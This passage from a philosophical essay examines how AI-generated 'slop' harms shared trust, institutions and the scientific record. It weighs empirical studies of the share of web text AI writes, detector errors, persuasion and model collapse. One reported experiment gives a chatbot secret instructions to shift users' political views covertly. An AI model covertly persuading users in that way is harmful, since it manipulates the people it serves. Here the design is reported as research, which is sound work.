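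If a byline credits a reporter with an article that the publisher knows a machine wrote, then on Shiffrin's account the byline is a lie even if every sentence below it is true. The publisher could answer that the reporter gathered the facts, so the byline is partly accurate. Bok's argument about fairness applies more easily. A byline carries authority because many reporters have put their names only on what they wrote. A publisher that puts bylines on machine-written articles benefits from their restraint and makes their own bylines a little less authoritative. Those reporters have a complaint even if no reader believes anything false about the news.

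### A good that nobody can have alone

The philosopher Joseph Raz defined a public good as a good whose distribution nobody controls, except that each person decides how much of their own share to take. Clean air is a public good only because nobody has found a practical way to meter it. Other goods, such as living in a tolerant society, are public by their nature. Here, a shared good means one that people can enjoy only together and from which nobody can easily be excluded.

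General trust in what people say is mostly a good of this kind. Companies can sell parts of it, such as a subscription to a careful news service or a tool that traces where a video came from. But even a very rich subscriber is affected by what jurors, voters and neighbours believe, and the news service's reporters still rely on strangers to tell them the truth.

The shared good is justified trust, which exists when people mostly tell the truth and others can sensibly believe them for that reason. Not all trust is worth protecting, since swindlers depend on it too. A biologist who exposes a colleague's invented data makes people trust biology less, but this helps the field. Synthetic content can damage justified trust by filling the record with errors that nobody notices, or by making people doubt speakers who deserve belief.

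In *Right-Based Moralities*, Raz calls public goods that are valuable in themselves "collective goods", and concludes that some fundamental moral duties don't derive from anyone's rights. If so, we might have a duty, owed to nobody in particular, not to erode trust. This could explain why it seems wrong to send the email that wastes half a minute of everyone's time, even if no reader has a right not to receive it. But breaching such a duty would wrong nobody, so Raz's conclusion would give us a reason to protect trust without making trust a moral patient.

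### Waldron's public assurance

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) explains in detail how speech might harm people by damaging a shared good. In a decent society, Waldron argues, people can go about their lives assured that others will treat them as equals and won't attack or exclude them. The state can't provide this assurance alone, because it depends on ordinary citizens giving it to one another. Hate speech attacks what Waldron calls "the public good of assurance", a phrase quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book.

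A teaching summary from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces Waldron's argument to three premises: assurances of justice are a public good; if they are, laws against activities that undermine them are legitimate; and public hate speech undermines them. In an essay for Eurozine, Waldron compares hate speech laws to environmental laws that protect people from sudden and slow-acting poisons.

Despite this comparison, the victims in Waldron's account are people. Suppose someone puts up a poster saying that a town's Muslims are not welcome. None of the Muslims who pass it believe it, and perhaps none of their neighbours do either, but those Muslims still lose some confidence that they can take their children to the park in peace. Like the reader in case C, they lose something without being misled.

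Trust in testimony is similar in that each honest speaker contributes to it and no government could supply it alone. But the poster tells particular people that they don't belong. A thousand redundant recipes are aimed at nobody, so whatever harm they do, they don't insult anyone's standing as an equal. The second premise is also too broad to apply to trust. It would permit a law against exposing invented data, since the biologist's announcement undermines trust in science.

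Waldron also has to show that speech has these effects. Bousquet, in *Words That Harm*, defends a view like Waldron's but accepts that it faces a causal challenge, which is to show that hate speech can erode people's dignity and that regulation can protect it. Anyone who says that synthetic content erodes general trust faces the same challenge, and can meet it only by measuring what people believe and whom they trust.

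### Whether the loss is more than the sum of its parts

A sceptic could accept that trust is a shared good and still deny that damaging it is a further harm. The argument would run as follows:

1. General trust matters only because of what it does for people.
2. What it does for people consists of benefits to individuals, including those not yet born.
3. So when trust declines, all that matters is which benefits individuals lose.
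4. So once we have counted each individual's loss, there is nothing left to count.

The argument is useful because it helps us avoid counting the same loss twice. If residents are hurt in a flood because fakes led them to ignore a genuine warning, we shouldn't count their injuries and then add "damage to trust" as a separate harm.

One reply is that the loss can't be measured one person at a time. Suppose a town sounds its flood siren whenever three of its 20 volunteer wardens report high water, and a real flood would bring reports from all 20. If the town stops believing any one warden, it loses nothing, because the other 19 can still set off the siren. Adding up these separate losses for all 20 wardens gives a total of zero. But if the town stops believing all of them, the siren won't sound when a flood comes.

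The example shows that we can't measure damage to trust by adding up the effect each small loss would have on its own. But it doesn't refute the sceptic, because the people who suffer when the siren stays silent are individual residents, and the sceptic can count what they lose when all the wardens lose credibility together.

The second premise is harder to defend when people benefit as a group. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters decides by a narrow margin to build a dam. A convincing video then seems to show officials throwing away ballots. People know that it may be fake, but nobody can prove that it is, and the losing side refuses to accept the result. Each resident's vote had only a tiny chance of deciding the matter, so none of them has lost much influence, but together they have lost a way of settling the dispute that both sides accept. No resident had an individual share of that, and compensating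 each of them for the inconvenience would still leave the town unable to decide about its dam.

The sceptic can say that settling disputes peacefully matters only because it makes people's lives go better. That seems right, so the first premise stands. We could accept Raz's idea that some shared goods are valuable in themselves and still keep that premise. Living among people who keep their word may be part of a good life as well as a means to other things, but it would still be part of some person's life.

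Damage to shared trust can therefore exceed the sum of what each person loses separately, even though only people are worse off. It is a weakly distinct harm if some of those people were never misled. Many of the town's residents were not misled, because they suspended judgment about the video.

### Deciding for a group

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) consider people who deliberately interfere with a group's decisions. They define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content spread "in order to manipulate beliefs to achieve political ends". They argue that shaping what a group can learn is essentially a way to make its decisions for it.

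Suppose the town would have voted 520 to 480 for the dam, but a campaign of synthetic articles misleads 21 supporters into voting against it, and the dam loses 501 to 499. The other 499 supporters saw through the articles and lost anyway. Their loss is a clear case of a weakly distinct harm. The 480 original opponents got what they wanted, so on the comparative account the campaign didn't harm them. They may still object that the town didn't really make the decision, as football fans might object if their team won because someone bribed the referee.

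Propaganda can also work without persuading the people who act on it. Klincewicz and colleagues distinguish the ideologues who direct a political movement from the officials who authorise its actions and the foot soldiers who carry them out. The officials need not believe the propaganda, as long as it gives them a plausible way to justify their decisions. A fabricated crime report could do this even if every official who cited it knew it was false, and the people arrested as a result would be harmed without having been misled.

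The content doesn't have to be false either. A news site can report crimes by white people as "crime" and crimes by Black people as "Black crime", as Breitbart has done, according to earlier research by Alfano and others. Each report may be accurate, but together they direct readers' attention to race. Personalised content is also harder to rebut. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so opponents can respond to it. If a campaign uses an AI system to write a different article for each voter, its opponents may never find out what they need to rebut.

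Shaping a group's information falls short of deciding for it. A trade union that hands out accurate leaflets shapes what voters know, and may change the result, but the voters still decide. Interference looks more like a takeover when it is hidden or when nobody has a fair chance to reply. Klincewicz and colleagues think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of targeting American voters with personalised advertisements in 2016, was unjustified, though they think newer tools are much more capable. Slopaganda also requires a political aim, so the term excludes most slop, whose makers usually want only clicks.

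### Institutions and the people who rely on them

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), the two law professors who proposed the three-part test for slop, also argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that institutions last only if people inside and outside them believe in their purpose and competence. They use "institutions" to mean the norms and values that people share in a field such as journalism or medicine, which organisations such as newspapers and hospitals put into practice. A newspaper loses legitimacy, for example, when it prints lies as news or fails to correct its mistakes.

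Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems weaken institutions even when they work as designed. People who hand over skilled tasks stop developing expertise. Automating a decision removes the moments when someone might have objected. People who deal with machines have fewer chances to form the relationships that hold an institution together. They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

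If a newspaper gives its routine court reports to an AI system, every report may be accurate, but no junior reporter will learn to notice when a lawyer is avoiding a question. That could be a serious loss, but it is more like dismissing the people who test a river's water than polluting the river. Much of Hartzog and Silbey's argument concerns such losses. Synthetic content pollutes the information environment when it makes outsiders stop believing that journalists check what they print.

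The law school dean Andrew Perlman replied by asking what AI destroys institutions "compared to". Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help, so whether a competent lawyer would be better is beside the point. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, notes that trust in institutions was falling long before chatbots, and compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. But he thinks Hartzog and Silbey are right to look at institutions as social processes, and not just at what institutions produce.

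Perlman's question is a good one, and "death sentence" claims far more than the argument supports. Showing how AI could weaken an institution doesn't establish how much it will, or whether people will adapt. Schmitz and Bryson propose using AI in public offices only where people remain accountable and can check the results. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such rules would survive the pressure to save time and money. They may be right, but the rules could survive in some offices and not in others.

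If AI does weaken journalism, the losses fall on reporters, readers and also people who never look at the news. They don't fall on journalism itself, because a set of norms can't have interests, even if a newspaper can. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that institutions don't think. A mayor who expects reporters to read the accounts is less likely to steal, which benefits everyone in the town. When the reporters lose their credibility, someone who has never bought a newspaper may pay higher taxes as a result.

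### The scientific literature as a commons

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) treats the scientific literature as a commons, something that nobody owns and everyone shares. Unlike grazing a common pasture, reading a paper doesn't use it up. If slop depletes this commons, it must therefore use up something other than the papers.

Williams finds the answer in the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's work on projects such as Linux and Wikipedia, whose contributors choose their own tasks and pool the results. Benkler regarded science as the most important example. All such projects need a way, such as peer review, to accept good contributions and reject bad ones. Sorting them depends on people's time and goodwill, and both can run out. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions made with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable. In October 2026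 arXiv announced new limits on how often researchers can submit papers. Williams also cites research that found more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025, and thinks the volume of bad contributions is reducing the enthusiasm of the volunteers who keep these projects going.

Some of the resulting harm falls on people nobody could identify. If an overworked editor overlooks a sound paper on a rare disease, patients may wait years longer for a treatment. They will never know they would have recovered sooner, and no one could trace the delay to a particular bad submission. Adding up individual complaints would not capture this harm, even though it falls on people.

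The main complaint in Williams's paper is about enclosure. Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners fenced off common land that villagers had used for grazing and firewood. Williams argues that AI companies are similarly turning shared knowledge into private wealth, since they train their models on it and return very little to the people who produced it. This may be unjust, but it is a different complaint from pollution, because a company could do either without the other. It could train on every scientific paper without publishing anything, or pay every author generously and then flood the journals with low-quality AI-generated papers.

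Williams acknowledges that AI also contributes in return, including many new results in mathematics, and considers comparing AI companies to sellers of fertiliser. Williams has reservations about the comparison because the companies seek fortunes, while most scholars do not work for profit. That difference matters for deciding who owes what to whom, but a correct proof is equally useful to other mathematicians no matter who profits from it. Whether synthetic content damages the literature depends on how much of that content is sound and how much work it takes to check.

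### The environment as a condition for acting well

Floridi has also defended infraethics, a more modest idea than information ethics. He thinks that besides roads and pipes, a society has a moral infrastructure of trust, openness, privacy and similar conditions that make it easier for people to act well. These conditions don't make people's aims good, but good aims can fail without them. Trust helps generous people cooperate, for example, but it can help a gang of fanatics just as much. On this view, the information environment matters because of what people can do with it, and people have no duties to the environment itself.

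Infraethics highlights a loss that is easy to miss, the loss of a chance to act on a good intention. Suppose that after an earthquake someone wants to give money to the survivors, but most of the appeals online use synthetic photographs and lead to fraudsters. Unable to tell which are real, the donor gives nothing. The survivors are clearly worse off. The donor hasn't been misled and has even saved some money, but has lost the chance to help.

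The idea also explains why damage to trust can matter before anyone suffers from it. A cracked pipe needs mending even when nobody is using the tap, because people will want water later. Since the need still depends on what happens to people, infraethics gives the sceptic no reason to abandon the first premise. The pages in case A do no such damage because nobody ever reads them. In case C, however, the reader who doubted the genuine flood video lost the chance to warn the neighbours as well as to escape.

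## What the evidence shows about machine-made content and its effects

To judge how much harm synthetic content does, we need to know how much exists, how much of it reaches people and how it affects them. The amount alone isn't enough, because pages that nobody reads don't waste anyone's time or make anyone doubt a newspaper. Researchers know more about the amount than about the effects.

### How much of the web AI has written

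In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

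The growth is mostly on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many others link to it and how well linked those others are. AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The share was also higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on .gov and .edu sites (about 6%).

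Other researchers have counted different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined only newly published websites, found through the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite counted new articles, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers.

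| Sample | Period | Share with AI writing or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| English-only pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 33% |
| English-language pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 35% |
| New English-language websites (Dolezal and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 35% |
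| New English-language articles (Graphite) | Since January 2025 | About 50% |
| American newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | 9% |

Some of these figures differ because some measure AI's share of new pages and others measure its share of all pages. Most of the web is old, so AI's share of the whole can keep rising for years even if its share of new articles stays at the one half Graphite found.

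### What detectors get wrong

The two estimates for English-language pages in the summer of 2026, 33% and 10%, are harder to reconcile because both teams sampled Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector. The detector is a free model from the company Pangram that looks for patterns typical of AI writing.

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. If machines wrote a share *p* of all pages, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

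flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated *f* from pages archived before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake, and *s* from text of known origin. For English-only pages, *f* was 4.5%, and the detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text.

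Suppose AI wrote 200 out of 1,000 pages. With those error rates, the detector would catch 144 of them and wrongly flag 36 of the 800 human-written pages, for a total of 180. That total is close to 200 because the missed pages and the false flags mostly cancel out, but people would have written one in five of the flagged pages.

Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages their detector flagged, without this kind of correction. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method. If it also missed 28% of machine-written pages, correcting for both errors would raise their 10% only to about 13%. Other differences in method must explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and removed menus and similar material before running the detector, and the two teams set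 different thresholds for flagging a page. We can be confident that the share has risen steeply, but for English-language pages it could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

Counts for other languages are less certain still, because in tests the detector caught only 36% of machine-written text that was not in English.

Detector errors can also harm people who were never misled. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. If the denial is true, the author has lost credibility because machine-written stories are common enough to make the accusation believable. Visokay and colleagues warn against treating a detector's score as proof of who wrote something.

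### Uploads and listeners

Music streaming shows that a large volume of AI-generated content can attract little attention. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), which gives figures to October 2026, reports that the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 a day, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that people had arranged the plays to collect royalties. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine plays of fully AI-generated tracks made up less than one in every 200 streams on the service.

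Uploading a track costs almost nothing, but total listening time hardly grows when uploads double. Deezer also keeps the tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The low listening figure therefore doesn't show that listeners would reject these tracks if Deezer promoted them like other music.

Deezer's count probably misses some tracks too. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the detector recognised only songs from certain tools and that people could get around it. Deezer says the detector has since become better at recognising music from unfamiliar tools. The company sells the detector to other firms, so it has reason both to stress the size of the problem and to make the detector accurate.

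Listeners don't seem to know how much AI-generated music they have. In a November 2026 survey from Deezer (2026), 74% of music streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, 57% had at least one such track. These were different groups of people, and one track in a large collection is not much. But some listeners are evidently wrong about who made some of their music, so they have been misled in the sense used here, even if they enjoy it no less.

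Fraudulent streams can reduce musicians' income even if no listener is misled. Streaming services usually divide much of their royalty money according to each artist's share of streams. If fraudulent plays make up 2% of the streams that count, everyone else shares 98% of that money. Deezer says it excludes streams from royalties when it detects fraud, so the loss comes from fraud that a service fails to catch. The fraud deceives the service but not the musicians who earn less, so their loss is a weakly distinct harm.

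Articles show a similar gap between supply and attention. AI now writes about half of new articles, but Graphite found that humans wrote 86% of the articles in search results. PageRank is another rough guide to attention, since it can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Across the whole period Visokay and colleagues studied, the most central sites held 4% of pages but would have received 30% of that person's time. Real readers don't click at random, but they too probably see less AI writing than page counts suggest.

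Recommendation systems can, however, increase exposure to AI-generated content. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, a report from a meeting at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, describe videos made for small children. One YouTube channel, JoJo Funland, has posted up to 50 new videos in a day. In February 2026 the *New York Times* analysed more than 1,000 short videos that YouTube had recommended to young children and found that the algorithm was heavily promoting AI-generated ones. Young children rarely type a search, so what they watch depends largely on recommendations. Pediatric researchers worry about the effects on children's development, whether or not the children believe anything false.

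### Persuasion when people aren't looking for it

AI systems can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also nearly three times as effective at raising real donations. Canvassers usually work face to face, so a written exchange may not have shown them at their best, but the gap is large.

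Such experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it has begun. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked how often one would begin in ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks, participants in one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

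The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The researchers had tried to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. They chose basic income, a policy on which many people have no settled opinion and which relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to the service, but the chatbot still never mentioned the policy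 to 40% of the group.

Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the smaller effect. If the instructions had no effect on people who never saw the policy mentioned, the average effect on the 60% who did was about 0.057 (0.034 divided by 0.6). That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief remarks in conversations about something else seem to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. In a separate test, participants paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and much of that effect remained three weeks later.

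These results weaken the claim that a chatbot company could easily change a society's opinions unnoticed, at least on a single policy over two months. They are less informative about a flood of articles and videos, which neither team studied. They also cover only the people a chatbot tried to persuade. What persuaded people do may still harm others, as when a campaign tips a close vote. In the town that voted 520 to 480 for its dam, though, a one-point shift would move only ten votes, too few to change the result.

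### Whether trust falls, and whether it should

Experiments on trust are closer to case C, where the reader never believes a fake. In one of the best, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations.

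But they also read the paper more. Daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5%, and after five months the readers were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions, or about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues attribute this to a reliable source becoming more valuable when other sources become harder to judge. Readers may trust every source a little less, including the paper, and still read the paper more.

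The readers in the experiment learned about fakes from an honest demonstration, so the result shows that awareness of fakes, without any deception, can lower trust in a source that has done nothing wrong. But it also shows that lower trust need not leave people worse informed, since they may turn to better sources. All of these readers already had a good newspaper to turn to. We can learn little from the experiment about people who don't have one, or about how much people would trust a stranger with no reputation who has filmed something important.

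In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) showed Americans sets of headlines in which between 17% and 83% were false. People who saw a higher proportion of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. The experiments on the liar's dividend varied only what politicians said, so they could not test whether falsehoods themselves reduce trust. This result is some evidence that they do. But the proportion of false headlines did not affect how accurate participants thought individual headlines were. Perhaps people say they trust the news less without becoming much less likely to believe any particular story.

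Case C assumes that the reader's suspicion is reasonable, so it matters whether the lower trust is warranted. Dolezal and colleagues found that most American adults believed AI was making false information more common online. But when the researchers checked samples of websites from 33 months, they found no significant link between the amount of AI writing and the rate of false statements. If anything, the rate was slightly lower in months with more AI writing.

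This is a fairly weak reason to think that some of the distrust is exaggerated. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Even if the error rate stays constant, the number of false pages rises as the web grows. The test also covered websites, so we can infer little from it about how far to trust a video of a flood from an anonymous account.

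People also seem to apply their doubts too widely. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, found that labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false. A small newsroom that uses AI to draft accurate reports may therefore lose credibility by disclosing it.

### Models trained on the output of other models

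Synthetic content might also damage the record itself. Developers train language models on web text, so a model may learn from the output of earlier models. Researchers call the resulting decline in model quality "model collapse".

A model trained on a limited sample of another model's output can lose rare words, facts and styles, much as copying a bag of marbles can lose a rare colour. Suppose a bag holds 100 marbles and only one is green. To make a new bag, we draw a marble, note its colour, put it back, and repeat this until we have 100 colours to copy. There is about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that we never draw the green one. If so, green will be missing from the new bag and every later copy.

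In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train a successor, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation was also trained on a tenth of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

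Developers usually keep old text when they collect new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) calculated how this affects error in a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after ten generations is ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate instead, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on. The total then never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. Keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with language and image models.

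Later work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that in some simple models even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. So keeping real data can prevent a progressive decline without making the synthetic data harmless. How much harm it does then depends largely on whether developers can filter out the bad material. Dolezal and colleagues think collapse is now a practical concern for the first stage of training, which uses text from the web, but probably not for later stages, which mostly use newly made data. They add that we don't know whether collapse would happen on a web that contains the output of many different models.

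Language models have become much more capable since 2022, while the share of synthetic text on the web was rising. This counts against the more dramatic predictions of harm from synthetic text, though the models might have improved even faster without it.

Model collapse also damages the models, not the original documents. The Wikipedia article about medieval churches still exists after the ninth generation of the model has lost its content. The loss falls on people who rely on a model for something rare, such as a speaker of a minority language who asks for help with a letter and gets nothing useful. They needn't believe anything false, so their loss is weakly distinct.

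### Knowledge that people stop looking for

People can also narrow what a society knows through their own choices. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson simulated a community whose members want to learn about the world. Each can pay full price to draw on the whole range of knowledge, or pay less for an AI system that offers only knowledge near the centre of that range. They judge from past results whether the wider search is worth the extra money. In the basic version, a 20% discount on the AI system left the community's shared beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

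Each member of this community gets only accurate information, and at a lower price, but together they lose knowledge of unusual facts that somebody may need later. Case D would involve this kind of harm on a large scale.

However, Peterson's simulation only shows how knowledge could narrow. It isn't evidence that this is happening, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Peterson assumes that AI never returns anything unusual, but AI systems have recently found many new results in mathematics. A chatbot can also help someone find an obscure paper they would never have come across on their own. The model also implies that people can avoid the collapse if they recognise the value of rare knowledge and keep investing in it.

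There is some evidence that published text is becoming more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the websites in each month's sample were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Sites with AI writing scored 0.070 on average and the others 0.053. The first score is about a third higher, but both are very low, as expected for random websites. They found no clear evidence that writing styles were becoming more alike, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed this was happening.

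Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *AI Epistemic Risks* and conclude that feedback loops between people and AI systems are already making the information both draw on more uniform. They also warn of persuasion and "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a machine), and argue that the three dangers probably make one another worse. That is plausible, but any combined effect is hard to estimate when the size of each effect is so uncertain. Offloading is also a different problem from pollution, as is the loss of expertise that worries Hartzog and Silbey.

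The public record can also get worse because people stop adding to it. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a good answer, but other people won't be able to find that answer on the web later. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available.

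This is a loss to people who were never misled, though again it isn't really pollution, since the shared supply of information is growing more slowly and nobody has contaminated it. The same is true of the costs of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in 2025 that crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Synthetic content itself is a heavier burden on small communities. Noroozian and colleagues point out that volunteers who edit an encyclopedia in a minority language have very little time to check facts, and that convincing but faulty articles take up a lot of it.

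### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation Reloaded? Fears About the Impact of Generative AI on Misinformation Are Overblown*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued against the common expectation that generative AI would cause a surge in successful misinformation. In their view, producing more misinformation would make little difference, because there was already far more than people wanted to read and a small group with strong views read most of it. They thought better quality would not help much either, since people who spread falsehoods could already make them look credible. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, especially since senders would still have to get people's attention.

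Much of the 2023 argument has held up well. Figures for music and search results show that the supply of synthetic content has grown enormously, while the attention it gets has grown much less. The experiment by Velez and colleagues also supports the point about attention. But AI seems to have become more persuasive in conversation than the argument implied. If more people choose to discuss politics with chatbots, the argument's reassurance about persuasion will apply to fewer people.

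The argument is also mainly about whether people will believe falsehoods. It is less reassuring for people who have to deal with everything they receive, such as the editors of *Clarkesworld* or of a scientific journal. For them, the number of submissions matters even if the public never sees the bad ones. Listeners and readers may get so little synthetic content partly because others filter it out. Deezer had to build a detector, which it used to keep more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026.

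Weedon and colleagues argue that the harm from slop may be spread over many people who each spend a little more time checking, which is much harder for platforms to measure than illegal content. If researchers study only harms with an obvious victim, they will tend to find that slop does little harm. That is a good reason to look for the smaller harms, though it doesn't show how large they are.

### Content that people want

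Kommers and colleagues argue that some slop meets a real demand, even though slop gets little attention. Their best example is a child who would love to see a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear. Plenty of videos show other fathers doing this, but the joke depends on it being the child's own. Before AI, the video would have been too much trouble to make, mostly because the father would have had to agree to dance. Economists use the term "optimum product diversity" for the balance between what people would gain from more variety and what it costs to produce. AI lowers that cost, so it becomes worthwhile to make things that only one family would enjoy.

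Nishal and colleagues reply that the example doesn't fit Kommers and colleagues' definition of slop. Slop is supposed to be suited to mass production and to lack anything particular to express, but the video is for one household and the child has something particular to express. This reply seems right. The definition used here also supports it, because slop is content that its makers put before people who didn't ask for it, and the child did ask. It is less clear that the father did, and Nishal and colleagues note that the example doesn't address whether he would consent.

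They also question whether the demand for slop is authentic, since technology companies design their products to keep people watching. Someone who watches synthetic videos for three hours may not be glad of it afterwards. But advertising and habit shape most of our tastes, and a taste that a company encouraged can still be worth satisfying. A better test might be whether people would choose the same content if the company made it easy to avoid. By that test, support for slop is mixed. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 41% said they would like to filter it out.

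Nishal and colleagues also reject the comparison with kitsch, because one could just as well defend spam by pointing out that critics have been wrong before. They think kitsch won respect because many people shared the same songs and pictures and talked about them for years, which is unlikely to happen with videos made for one viewer. They contrast slop with fan fiction, whose writers share characters and conventions and give one another feedback.

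Some synthetic content becomes shared culture. Weedon and colleagues describe how TikTok users in early 2025 copied and remixed "Italian Brainrot", a family of absurd AI-made characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head. AI-generated content can also be politically valuable. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, news organisations used synthetic presenters to read reports by human journalists, so that the journalists would not have to show their faces. A rule that treated all synthetic content as pollution would have included those broadcasts.

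None of this shows how slop affects other people. A million viewers may enjoy a channel that also makes it harder for a human animator to find an audience. But a company can sometimes help both the people who want synthetic content and those who don't. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users exclude fully AI-generated music from their searches while keeping it available to others. The filter will cover only tracks that the detector recognises as AI-generated.

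## Responsibility when no single output makes a difference

If slop mostly wastes a little of each person's time, across a great many people, perhaps no single person who publishes it does noticeable harm. Car exhaust raises the same difficulty, because no single car makes the air unhealthy but a city full of cars can. Joel Feinberg discussed such cases in *Harm to Others* (1984) and called the result an accumulative harm. Kernohan explains in *Rights against Polluters* that many people's actions together bring about such a harm, though no one person's action would be enough to cause it.

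Feinberg thought we can't tell whether an emission is wrongful from the emission alone. Driving is useful, and a ban on all exhaust would do more harm than the exhaust does, so a government first has to decide how much pollution the air can take and divide that amount among the people who want to drive, heat their homes and run factories. Polluters then act wrongfully if they exceed their share.

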